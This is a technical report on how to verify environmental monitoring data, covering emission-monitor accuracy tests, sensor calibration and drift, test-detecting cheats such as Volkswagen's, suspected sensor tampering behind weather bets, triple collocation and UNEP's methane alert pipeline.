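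After at least nine runs, the team calculates four quantities. In the table below, R is the reference result, M is the result from the monitor or model, d is R − M for one run, and n is the number of runs. A bar marks an average. The example uses a model that predicts nitrogen oxides from a hypothetical gas turbine. Over nine runs, the reference method averages 120 ppm, the model averages 115 ppm, and the differences are 4, 6, 2, 5, 7, 3, 6, 4 and 8 ppm.

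| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | d̄ = Σd / n | 45 / 9 = 5 ppm |
| Standard deviation | S = √[(Σd² − (Σd)²/n) / (n − 1)] | √[(255 − 225) / 8] = 1.94 ppm |
| Confidence coefficient | cc = t × S / √n | 2.306 × 1.94 / 3 = 1.49 ppm |
| Relative accuracy | (d̄ + cc) / R̄, ignoring the sign of d̄ | (5 + 1.49) / 120 = 5.4% |

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.306 for nine runs. The confidence coefficient is half the width of a 95% confidence interval around the mean difference, so relative accuracy uses the end of that interval farther from zero as the error. A short or erratic test widens the interval and therefore worsens the monitor's result.

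Relative accuracy describes the average over a test, not any single hour. In this example, a model with no mean difference could have run-to-run differences from the reference with a standard deviation of 15 ppm and still have a relative accuracy below 10%.

The US rules let a team perform extra runs and discard up to three, provided that at least nine remain and the team reports the discarded results. Discarding runs can change the outcome. Suppose the turbine test had three more runs, with differences of 20, 22 and 24 ppm, and the reference mean stayed at 120 ppm. Relative accuracy would be 11.9% with all twelve runs and the original 5.4% without those three. A reviewer should repeat the calculation with every run included and ask why the team discarded any.

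### Replacing the monitor with a model

A stack monitor is expensive and needs daily maintenance to prevent drift, so some plants instead use a predictive emission monitoring system, which estimates emissions from process data such as temperatures and pressures. Machine learning has improved these models. In *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023), XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, predicted emissions measured on a test bed more accurately on average than an industry model based on chemical kinetics.

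A US plant that wants to use predicted emissions to show compliance must follow Performance Specification 16 (PS-16). EPA introduced it in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), and the text in force in August 2026 is in eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*.

The operator must finish training the model before certification begins. Otherwise the model could learn from the runs meant to test it. If the model uses linear or nonlinear regression, the operator must also make the paired training data available, so a reviewer can check whether they include winter days, for example. PS-16 does not mention machine learning, but a neural network that learns to predict emissions from process data is a form of nonlinear regression, so this requirement should cover it.

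The operator also declares a minimum and maximum for each input, known as the operating envelope. Predictions from inputs outside the envelope do not count towards compliance. If the operator has no data to justify the envelope, it is limited to the range that occurred during certification. Because the limits apply to each input separately, the envelope can still include combinations that were absent from the training data. For example, a turbine may have supplied training data at full load in winter and at half load in summer. If it then runs at full load in a heatwave, load and air temperature are both within their limits, but the model was not trained on that combination.

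The operator must check each input daily for a defective sensor, for instance by comparing duplicate sensors. Some systems replace a failed sensor's reading with an estimate from the other inputs. The system then predicts emissions using that estimate, and the operator needs prior approval to use the resulting figure.

The table shows the tests for a model that a plant uses to demonstrate continual compliance. A model used only to report excess emissions needs nine certification runs instead of 27, and no statistical tests.

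| Test | Timing | Minimum work | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Before the plant reports any data as quality-assured | 27 runs: nine each at low, middle and high load | Relative accuracy limit at every load, plus statistical tests |
| Sensor check | Daily | Check of every input | No defective sensor |
| Quarterly audit | Each quarter without a yearly test | Three 30-minute comparisons, with a portable analyser or the reference method | Mean within 10% of the reference above 100 ppm |
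| Yearly test | Once every four quarters | Nine runs at normal load | Relative accuracy limit |

The relative accuracy limit is 10% above 100 ppm and 20% between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the mean difference may not exceed 2 ppm. Commenters asked for this sliding scale because the reference method's error matters more at low concentrations. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) confirms that the quarterly audits also have a sliding scale. Some commenters objected that ordinary stack monitors have to meet only a 20% limit. EPA replied that the older limit reflected the equipment of the 1970s and that most of the predictive systems it had data on could repeatedly meet 10%.

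The accuracy limit can be looser than it appears because, when emissions average less than half the legal limit, the team divides by the legal limit instead of the reference mean. If the turbine's legal limit were 300 ppm, the model's relative accuracy would be 2.2% instead of 5.4%, and the model could be wrong by almost 30 ppm, a quarter of the turbine's real emissions, and still pass. The rules for most ordinary stack monitors halve the allowed percentage when the team makes this substitution, but PS-16 does not.

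### Bias, variance and correlation

Certification for compliance use includes three statistical tests. The bias test uses only the nine runs at middle load, and we can assume that the turbine example shows those runs. The model is biased if the mean difference exceeds the confidence coefficient. Here 5 is greater than 1.49, so the model passes on relative accuracy but fails the bias test. The operator may still use it, but must multiply its future predictions by

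B = 1 + d̄ / M̄ = 1 + 5/115 = 1.043,

an increase of about 4%. This raises the model's mean from 115 to 120 ppm.

A noisier model can avoid the correction. If the mean difference were still 5 ppm but the standard deviation were 8 ppm, the confidence coefficient would be 6.1 ppm. The model would pass both the bias test and the relative accuracy test, at 9.3%, so the plant could go on under-reporting by 5 ppm. The bias test also detects only under-reporting, because a model that reads too high has a negative mean difference and needs no correction. That suits a regulator who worries about hidden emissions, but someone who feeds the predictions into another system would want to correct errors in both directions.

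A single correction factor corrects the average error but not its cause. If the model was accurate at low load, multiplying by 1.043 adds a 4% error there. EPA's *Sources of Bias in the Data Acquisition and Handling System* (2015), a guide for ordinary stack monitors, describes a similar factor as a regulatory remedy, not a technical correction, and advises operators to remove the sources of bias so that they don't need one.

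The second test, the F-test, divides the variance of the model's results by the variance of the reference results at each load. With nine runs, the model fails if the ratio exceeds about 3.4. This test catches predictions that vary too much, but a model with almost constant output passes easily. The correlation test partly compensates by requiring a correlation of at least 0.8 between model and reference across all 27 pairs, although the rules waive it where, for example, the plant cannot vary its emissions enough. Correlation is insensitive to scale, so a model that always predicted half the true value would have a correlation of 1, and only the relative accuracy test would detect the error. If emissions differ strongly among the three loads, a model that responds only to load may well reach 0.8.

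### What the runs leave out

At 21 minutes a run, certification takes about nine and a half hours of sampling. After that, three quarterly audits and a yearly test take less than eight hours in total, or under 0.1% of the year. The yearly test is done at normal load, and EPA has confirmed that the quarterly audits need not cover several loads. A model could therefore become inaccurate at low load and still pass every later audit. The operator must recertify after a failed audit or a change that could significantly alter emissions, such as a modified process or an ageing turbine, but someone must first recognise that the change matters.

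A company with many turbines may want to use one model for all of them. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) had emissions measurements from one turbine and only operating data from 56 others. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, they trained a group of neural networks and gave each prediction a trust score. The score falls when the networks disagree or when the inputs are far from the training data. The distance measure accounts for correlations between features, so it can catch unfamiliar combinations that an operating envelope misses. Keeping only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the average error by about two thirds.

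But Potts and colleagues could calculate that error only where they had measurements. For the other 56 turbines, a low score is a good reason to send a test team, but a high score isn't independent evidence of accuracy because it comes from the model. PS-16 defines relative accuracy by a comparison at the source, so each turbine would need its own reference test.

### Co-locating low-cost air sensors

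For low-cost air sensors, the equivalent test is co-location. The city mounts its sensors within a few metres of a reference station's inlet, leaves them there for several weeks and compares the hourly or daily means. It can then fit a correction such as

reference = a + b × sensor + c × humidity,

and test it on days that it left out of the fitting.

If PM2.5 never rose above 25 µg/m³ during co-location, the correction is untested near the limit of 35 µg/m³. The city could use the operating envelope from PS-16 by recording the ranges of concentration, temperature and humidity during co-location and flagging later readings outside them.

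The correction may also fail in another place. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, paired cheaper sensors with better ones at five spots in one university laboratory. For particles up to 1 micrometre across, the average gap between the two ranged from 2.0 µg/m³ at one spot to 3.9 µg/m³ near the entrance. Even within a single room, subtracting the same amount from every sensor would not have corrected them all. In the city, taking a portable reference instrument to some of the street sites would test directly whether the correction works there.

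### Drift between tests

A correction that works at first can fail later as the sensors age. Yun and colleagues designed a test for this that fits a calibration model to data from an initial period and then applies it to readings from later months. Drift is hard to isolate in their data because the reference for particles was itself an inexpensive optical sensor, which may have drifted too. The data also ran from January to July, so the effects of ageing are hard to separate from those of season and ventilation.

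If a sensor drifts until it reads 10% low, it will show 34.2 µg/m³ when the true concentration is 38 µg/m³. To detect this, the city has to repeat the co-location for long enough, and the confidence coefficient gives a rough idea of how long. Suppose the daily difference between sensor and station has a standard deviation of 4 µg/m³. The confidence coefficient is then 3.1 µg/m³ after nine days, which is too large to detect a drift of 2 µg/m³, and 1.5 µg/m³ after 30 days, which is small enough. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so the real test should be longer.

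The city could leave two of its forty sensors permanently at a reference station. Because all forty are the same model and age, these two would reveal drift shared by the whole network, but not a fault in one of the other sensors, such as a spider inside it. When staff bring in a sensor for comparison, they should test it before cleaning it, because it may be accurate once cleaned even if it had been wrong for months. US rules for ordinary stack monitors also require operators to measure drift before they adjust the monitor, or in a way that still lets them determine how much it had drifted.

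Operators also check those monitors daily by comparing readings with known values, for instance from a cylinder of gas. Under the January 2021 text of EPA's *Procedure 1. Quality Assurance Requirements for Gas Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems*, a monitor with a range of 200 ppm and an allowed drift of 2.5%, or 5 ppm, is "out of control" if it drifts by more than 10 ppm on five days in a row or more than 20 ppm on any one day. The plant then cannot use the monitor's data for compliance until it has fixed the problem. After a failed quarterly audit, however, the out-of-control period starts only when the audit's sampling ends, so earlier readings still count even if the drift began two months before.

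A predictive model cannot be tested with a reference gas, so its daily checks cover only its inputs. If a burner wears and produces more nitrogen oxides at the same temperatures and pressures, every sensor can pass its check while the model's predictions are too low. Some commenters on PS-16 wanted to abolish the quarterly audits because they considered predictive systems inherently reliable. EPA kept the audits, saying it knew of no data showing that these systems stay accurate over long periods.

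### When behaviour changes under test

A reference test is poor evidence of how equipment ordinarily performs if the equipment behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do this. In the official US test, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation that EPA issued in September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It then ran the emission controls in a mode that met the legal limit. On the road it made the controls less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

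The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of emissions in the laboratory, not on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. In results published in 2014, the two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

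The software detected the test from the way the car moved, so an unannounced visit to the laboratory would not have helped. Unannounced visits help when people could otherwise prepare for the test. Before a scheduled stack test, staff can tune the burners, choose a cleaner fuel and hold the load steady. If a plant switches off a pollution control on one day in ten, it can easily avoid doing so on a scheduled test date, but ten visits on random days would have a 65% chance of catching it at least once. In-use testing measures equipment during its normal work, which makes the test harder for software to recognise.

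In-use tests also have weaknesses, because traffic and weather vary and portable instruments are usually less accurate than a laboratory's. The US field-testing rules that J. J. Keller reproduces cover portable systems for engines that remain installed in vehicles or equipment. (These portable systems are abbreviated to PEMS, as are predictive ones.) Slides from the OSAR Conference (2024) describe comparisons of portable instruments with a mobile reference laboratory. EPA used these comparisons to help decide how much measurement error to allow for in its rule for heavy-duty engines from 2027. When the European Union added road tests for new car models in 2017, it at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to allow for instrument error. Such allowances can hide a small excess over the limit, but they do little to hide one as large as Volkswagen's.

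Behaviour during tests can also differ from ordinary behaviour without deception. PS-16 runs use chosen loads, while a turbine that starts and stops every day spends much of its time between those loads. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the model's inputs on test days with those from the rest of the year.

For the city controller, an auditor could pick a sensor at random, place a portable reference instrument beside it for a few days without telling the city, and only then ask for the sensor's readings. If the city had already signed and timestamped the readings, it could not change them to match the reference instrument's. Staff might still notice a new instrument on the lamp post, so the auditor should also check whether the sensor's readings shifted relative to its neighbours' on the day the instrument arrived.

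## Comparing sources that fail in different ways

On the evening of 15 April 2026, a temperature sensor at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a rise from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. The temperature had already reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The same station had recorded a sudden jump of 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. Both jumps set the station's highest temperature for the day, which the betting website Polymarket used to settle bets on the weather in Paris.

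One bettor staked $119 that 18 °C would not be the high on 15 April and made $21,398 in profit, about 180 times the stake, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Accounts of the winnings on 6 April differ. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes a $735 stake that won nearly $14,000, while Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives one user's profit as almost €30,000. People bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, and each contract attracted more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

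Outsiders noticed the problem by comparing stations. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both spikes to the national weather service, Météo-France, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies data for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets certain conditions. He told DL News that no neighbouring observation showed the jump.

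Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and its analysis of the data. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. Météo-France said in late August that the investigation was ongoing, as Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports. The isolated spikes are on record, but tampering remains a suspicion, and a winning bet does not show that the bettor went near the sensor.

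The automated decision in this case settled a bet and was not made by an AI system. Polymarket let the settled bets stand and, on 19 April, switched to the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport. The new rule has the same weakness because it also depends on a single station. If the rule used the median of three stations, one false reading could not push the result outside the range of the other two readings.

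A brief spike also affects a daily maximum more than a daily mean. A single reading can set the maximum, whereas a 5 °C spike lasting half an hour would raise the mean by only 0.1 °C. The city controller is safer in this respect because it uses a daily mean.

### Checking a reading against its neighbours

A neighbour check predicts each reading from nearby stations and flags the reading if its difference from the prediction is unusually large. The prediction requires past data on how the site's readings normally relate to those of its neighbours, since a station on a hill may always be 2 °C colder than one in the valley. A typical rule flags differences of more than three standard deviations.

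The check becomes weaker as stations get farther apart. Suppose the daily PM2.5 reading at one city sensor has a standard deviation of 10 µg/m³, and ρ is its correlation with the prediction from its neighbours. The gap between the reading and the prediction then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − ρ²). The table applies this to a day when the sensor reads 15 µg/m³ too low, assuming the gaps are normally distributed.

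| | Close neighbours (ρ = 0.95) | Distant neighbours (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 3.1 µg/m³ | 8.0 µg/m³ |
| Gap needed for a flag | 9.4 µg/m³ | 24 µg/m³ |
| Chance of flagging the false reading | 96% | 13% |

When the neighbouring sensors are far away, the check would usually miss an error that lowered a reading from 45 µg/m³ to 30 and so hid a day above the limit of 35. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Even with a threshold of three standard deviations, checking the daily means of forty working sensors would produce about 39 false alarms a year.

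Real local extremes also trigger the check. If a warehouse burns down, the nearest sensor may read 180 µg/m³ while its neighbours read 20. Software that deletes outliers would discard the most important reading in the city. It is safer to keep the reading, flag it and calculate the decision with and without it. If the restriction is the same either way, staff have time to investigate.

Other evidence can help explain a flagged reading. If a unit contains two particle sensors and they disagree, one of them is probably faulty. If they agree with each other but not with neighbouring units, the air at the inlet may really be different, but the cause could be a fire or someone interfering. Smoke from a fire should reach sensors downwind a little later.

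A second instrument at the same spot does not always add independent evidence. On 15 April, the relative humidity at Charles de Gaulle also fell abruptly. But warming air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, whatever the heat source. The fall in humidity therefore suggests that the air at the sensor did get warmer, but it is not evidence that the weather caused the warming.

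Some betting markets now use neighbour checks. In August 2026, Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, announced a deal with The Weather Company, which compares readings with those from nearby stations and with a weather model's analysis before Kalshi uses them to settle contracts. The company also collects data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations, so it should often have a nearby station to compare against. The model's analysis may be less independent than it looks, because such analyses often use readings from the official stations.

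A neighbour check cannot reveal an error that all forty sensors share. To find one, the city has to compare different kinds of source.

### Estimating errors without trusting any one source

Triple collocation estimates the typical size of the errors in three sources without treating any of them as the truth. Researchers often use it for quantities such as soil moisture and ocean wind, where even the best measurements have substantial errors. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) sets out a version that follows Ad Stoffelen, who proposed the method.

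Let t be the true daily PM2.5 concentration, averaged over the city. The controller's estimate is x, the reference network's is y and the satellite's is z. The model for the controller is

x = aₓt + bₓ + eₓ,

where aₓ is a scaling factor, bₓ is a constant offset and eₓ is a random error. The other two sources have their own versions of this equation. The method assumes that the three random errors are unrelated to one another and to the true concentration.

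Let V be the variance of t over many days. The variance of x is then aₓ²V plus the error variance that we want to find. The covariance of two sources measures how much they vary together. Since the errors are unrelated, only the true concentration contributes to it:

Cov(x,y) = aₓa_yV, Cov(x,z) = aₓa_zV, Cov(y,z) = a_ya_zV.

Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third leaves aₓ²V, which is the part of the controller's variance that comes from real changes in pollution. Subtracting it gives

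error variance of x = Var(x) − Cov(x,y)Cov(x,z)/Cov(y,z).

Swapping the letters gives the formulas for y and z.

For a worked example, suppose the satellite provider supplies a map that it tuned without the city's stations, and the city has not yet trained the controller on them. All three scaling factors are 1. The true variance is 100, and the error variances are 25 for the controller, 9 for the reference network and 36 for the satellite, all in (µg/m³)². The variances of the three series are therefore 125, 109 and 136, and every covariance is 100. For the controller, the formula gives

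125 − 100 × 100/100 = 25,

which is correct. It also recovers 9 for the reference network and 36 for the satellite.

When the scaling factors are equal, the method roughly averages the product (x − y)(x − z) over all days. If the controller alone is 5 µg/m³ too high, both differences are 5 and the product is 25. If only the reference network is wrong, x − z is zero, so the product is too. Errors in the controller alone therefore raise the average.

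That average needs a lot of data. If errors are normally distributed and independent from day to day, an estimate of the controller's error variance from 100 days of data would have a standard error of about 5, so estimates from 15 to 35 would be unsurprising. A full year would reduce the standard error to just under 3. Real errors often persist for several days, so the necessary period is longer.

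The method also cannot detect a constant offset, because adding 4 µg/m³ to every reading does not change any variance or covariance. It describes typical errors over a long period, so it is unsuited to finding a brief spike like the ones in Paris. The city would need neighbour checks for single readings and reference tests for offsets.

### When two of the sources share an error

Now suppose the city trains the controller on the reference network. If the stations read too low on certain days, the controller learns to do the same. Let the errors of the two sources have a covariance of 8 and keep everything else unchanged, including the true error variances. Cov(x,y) rises from 100 to 108, and the estimates become:

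- Controller: 125 − 108 × 100/100 = 17
- Reference network: 109 − 108 × 100/100 = 1
- Satellite: 136 − 100 × 100/108 = 43.4

| Source | True error variance | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| Reference network | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Satellite | 36 | 36 | About 43 |

The two dependent sources now look better than they are, and the independent one looks worse. The formula treats any variation that the controller and the stations share as real pollution. When the satellite does not show that variation, the formula counts the difference as satellite error. A city that used these results to choose its data might drop the satellite, its only independent source.

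The calculation also gives the satellite the wrong scaling factor relative to the stations. The result is Cov(x,z)/Cov(x,y), or 100/108, so the satellite seems to understate every change in pollution by 7%. If the city corrected for this, it would introduce an error into an accurately scaled product.

Sometimes an impossible estimate reveals the problem. If the shared covariance were 10 instead of 8, the estimated error variance of the reference network would be −1, and a variance can't be negative. At 8, all three estimates are positive and show no sign of a problem.

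Errors in different sources are often correlated in practice. Yilmaz and Crow (2014), in *Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, tested the assumptions of triple collocation at four heavily instrumented watersheds. They used a satellite radar product, a passive microwave product and a land surface model. Correlated errors biased the method's error estimates much more than errors that depended on the true soil moisture, and the method generally underestimated the true random error.

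Balasubramaniam and Ruf examined about 2 million matched estimates of ocean wind speed from three satellite systems and ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model). The satellite instruments work on different physical principles, yet their errors were correlated. One likely reason is that developers calibrate these products against one another. ERA5 takes in data from two of the satellite systems, and the developers of the third used ERA5 to build their wind product. AI weather models that learn from reanalysis depend on it in a similar way.

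However, the size of the correlation in the wind data is uncertain. Balasubramaniam and Ruf calculated each satellite's error as its difference from ERA5, so any mistake in ERA5 appears in all the differences and makes them correlate. The correlations changed when one of the satellite systems replaced ERA5 as the standard.

They also ran simulations, in which the size of the error in the estimated variances depended on which sources shared an error. A correlation between the calibration reference and one other source changed the estimates by less than 5%. A correlation between the other two sources distorted them far more, and in one set of simulations the calculation started to fail once that correlation reached about 30%. These thresholds are specific to the simulated winds and do not apply to the city. In the example above, a covariance of 8 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.53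 between the controller and the stations, and it hides 89% of the stations' error variance.

Sources can also share an error because they describe areas of similar size. A station measures the air at one point, while the satellite and the controller's grid average over larger areas, so the satellite and the grid may both miss a narrow band of pollution beside a main road. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) explains that some shared error of this kind should be expected whenever three sources cover different areas. Before using triple collocation, the city should decide whether t means the concentration at the stations or the average over a grid cell. If it means the grid average, the band's effect on the station's reading counts as an error.

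### Adding a fourth source

A fourth source can reveal some shared errors. Suppose the university's filter sampler, w, has errors unrelated to those of the other three sources. If no two sources shared an error, these three products would be equal:

Cov(x,y)Cov(z,w), Cov(x,z)Cov(y,w), Cov(x,w)Cov(y,z).

After the city trains the controller on its stations, the first product is 108 × 100 = 10,800, while the other two are 10,000. The mismatch means that the controller and the stations share an error, or that the satellite and the sampler do. The checker cannot tell which from the products alone, but the controller's training on the stations strongly suggests the first explanation. The checker can then leave out the stations and apply triple collocation to the controller, satellite and sampler, which again gives 25 for the controller.

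This works only if the sampler is independent of the controller. Both the sampler and the city's stations weigh particles on filters, and some particles evaporate from a filter before anyone weighs it. A controller trained on the stations' data would leave out those particles too, so it could share an error with the sampler even though it never used the sampler's data.

### Errors that fit the model

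Every consistency test relies on a model of how readings should relate to one another. In the test-ban network, for example, analysts know roughly when seismic waves should reach each station. A test can detect readings that conflict with its model, but not false readings that fit it.

Research on power grids made this limit clear. Grid operators use a large set of meters to estimate the state of the network, then look for meters that disagree with the estimate. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that an attacker who knows the network's configuration can add false data that shift the estimate without changing the result of this check. According to *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, people had previously assumed that the check would also stop deliberate changes to the readings.

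In a simple linear model, the readings are m = Hs + e, where s is the true state, H describes how the state determines the readings and e is measurement error. The operator estimates s and checks how far the readings are from the values calculated from that estimate. If false data add Hc to the readings, the readings become H(s + c) + e. A true state of s + c would have produced the same readings, so a test that uses only m and H cannot distinguish the two cases.

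The same effect can occur in the city. Suppose three stations are equally spaced along a road and pollution normally changes evenly from one end to the other, so the middle reading should be the average of the other two. True concentrations of 20, 30 and 40 µg/m³ pass this test. If only the middle reading is wrong, at 25, the readings fail. But if the first is also wrong, at 10, they pass because 25 is the average of 10 and 40.

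Errors can fit the model without an attacker. If all three stations age in the same way and read 10% low, they report 18, 27 and 36, which also pass.

### Protected measurements

One remedy is to secure some measurements so well that nobody can plausibly falsify them. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) mentions guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communications as ways to do this. It also cites a proof that protecting a "basic" set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable attacks on a power grid. The basic set contains as many measurements as the model has unknowns.

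The two unknowns are the overall level of pollution and how fast it changes along the road. Protecting the two end stations determines both, so the city can detect any false reading in the middle. Protecting only the station at the high end is not enough, because readings of 10, 25 and 40 would still pass. Adding a second protected instrument at that end would not help, because the pair still could not measure the change along the road.

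A few protected measurements are therefore enough only when a few numbers describe the whole pattern. A large power grid can have several hundred unknowns, which makes full protection expensive. Even a large set of protected measurements can leave most of the estimate open to attack if it is badly chosen. A detailed pollution map could have just as many unknowns as the grid.

The city can reduce the cost by protecting only the quantity that triggers its decision. If a restriction depends only on the average along the road, protecting the middle station is enough in this example. The model assumes that pollution changes evenly along the road, so the average equals the middle value. False readings at the two ends can therefore pass the test only if they leave the average unchanged. This no longer holds if pollution stops changing evenly, for instance because of roadworks at one end.

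Protected stations also have to be accurate. A locked and guarded station that reads 10% low would make correct readings elsewhere look suspicious, so protected stations need regular tests against a reference more than other stations do.

### How many bad sensors a network can tolerate

If the city cannot protect any sensor, it can still rely on redundancy, as long as only some of the sensors are wrong. Ignoring ordinary measurement noise, the city can detect up to k bad sensors if the readings left after removing any k sensors still determine the state. To identify the bad sensors, it needs the readings left after removing any 2k sensors to determine the state. The number doubles because the city must distinguish between two possible explanations, which may involve different sets of k bad sensors.

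| What the sensors measure | Sensors needed to detect k bad ones | Sensors needed to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| The same air | k + 1 | 2k + 1 |
| Pollution that changes evenly along a road | k + 2 | 2k + 2 |

Three stations on the road can therefore reveal that one reading is wrong, but not which one. If the readings are 20, 25 and 40, the middle one may be 5 too low or the first may be 10 too high. A fourth station at a different point would show which reading is wrong.

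By the same count, comparing 40 sensors along the road could identify up to 19 bad ones. Noise lowers that number in practice, because small errors look like ordinary variation. The count also assumes that at least 21 sensors are right, so it does not protect against an error that all 40 share.

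## Existing verification pipelines for methane, forests, weather and air

The city would have to build most of its checks itself, but organisations already run pipelines to confirm or reject initial signals about methane, forests, weather and ambient air. These pipelines differ in who checks the signals and how many they have time to check.

### Methane: from a satellite image to an operator's reply

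Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths, so a large leak shows up in a satellite image as a patch where those wavelengths are weaker. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses this effect in its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which gathers data from more than 30 satellite instruments and alerts governments and companies to large leaks.

An AI model scans each new image for possible plumes. At least two analysts then review a candidate independently, and a third must confirm it before UNEP notifies anyone (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025, *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*). The analysts consider the wind direction, nearby oil and gas equipment and other images of the same place, because some minerals and structures on the ground can look like methane. The table covers the model's first eleven months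 of use on three instruments.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flags the model raised | About 144,000 |
| Flags analysts had reviewed | 31,589 |
| Reviewed flags that were real plumes | 2,851 |
| Plumes the model missed but analysts found | 1,076 |
| Plumes UNEP included in alerts | 834 |

About one in eleven reviewed flags was real, and more than three quarters of the flags were still unreviewed. UNEP sent alerts only for oil and gas until 2026, which probably explains much of the drop from 2,851 plumes to 834.

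The model found 73% of the plumes that analysts confirmed. Its true detection rate is probably lower, because this count excludes plumes that both the model and the analysts missed. The figure was only 63% for coal mines. Coal plumes often occur in mountains, where they have different shapes, and the training data contained few of them. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) gives a higher figure of 80–85% for MARS as a whole.

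The review removes many false alarms, but it is only partly an independent check. Analysts see the model's outline on the image before they decide, and they usually judge the same image the model used. The model is also trained on their past decisions, so if they habitually overlook faint plumes over dark ground, it will learn to overlook them too.

UNEP usually sends an alert one to seven days after the satellite pass, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide the International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote with UNEP's methane observatory. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 15 days. Either is quick enough to help with a broken valve, but a two-hour emergency release would be over before the alert arrived.

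In one case in Libya, wind had blown out a flare, the flame that burns off unwanted gas, and methane was escaping unburned. The model flagged the plume, UNEP notified the operator, and the operator relit the flare on 6 June 2025. Later images showed no plume.

UNEP (2026) reports that 13% of methane alerts get a reply. A reply means that someone investigated and sent back information, not necessarily that anyone fixed the leak. In countries that have appointed a contact for the alerts, nearly a third of sources get a response, compared with 2% elsewhere. The IEA credits the appointments for the difference, but governments that appoint a contact may already have been more willing to respond.

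By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed fixes at 46 sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). UNEP had sent alerts about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources by early that year, so about 3% had a confirmed fix. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues explain that most plumes with a known cause came from permitted short events, such as planned work and emergency releases, and that some repairs take years. But governments and companies gave causes for only about 170 sources, and operators with embarrassing leaks have the least reason to reply.

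Some replies to alerts are also wrong. After an alert about a site in Neuquén, Argentina, provincial inspectors found that the operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to its initial reports. They gave the company ten days to stop and to install a remote ignition system. Within weeks, satellite images showed a working flare and no methane.

The IEA guide recommends that governments finish the whole process within 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent. It also warns officials not to dismiss an alert just because an operator finds nothing on site, since the leak may have been brief.

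### Blind tests with metered leaks

In a controlled-release test, a team releases methane through a flow meter while satellites or aircraft pass overhead. The analysts who interpret the images know where to look, but not how much gas, if any, is being released. The flow meter provides the reference measurement, much as the test team's own equipment does in a smokestack test.

In one such test, researchers released gas 82 times over two months, and six teams submitted 134 estimates from satellite data. When gas was flowing, the teams detected it 46 times and missed it 41 times. They also correctly reported no gas all 34 times there was none. Of their estimates of leak size, 55% were within 50% of the metered value.

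With zero false alarms in 34 chances, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. A detection by a skilled team is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but an image showing no plume is much weaker evidence that a leak has stopped. If a leak had a 47% chance of escaping detection on every pass, as in this test, three passes in a row would still have a 10% chance of missing it. Many leaks in UNEP's alerts are far larger than the smallest test releases, so an image showing no plume at one of those sites is stronger evidence, though it cannot rule out an intermittent leak.

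Errors in size often come from the wind. A common method estimates the emission rate as

Q = U × M / L,

where M is the mass of extra methane in the plume, L is the plume's length and U is an effective wind speed. With 1,000 kg in a plume 2 km long and a wind of 10.8 km/h, the leak is 5.4 tonnes an hour, which puts it in the IEA guide's most urgent class. If the wind was really 9 km/h, the leak was 4.5 tonnes an hour, below that class's threshold of 5. Růžička and colleagues took their wind data from a NASA weather product. Teams that use the same product share its errors.

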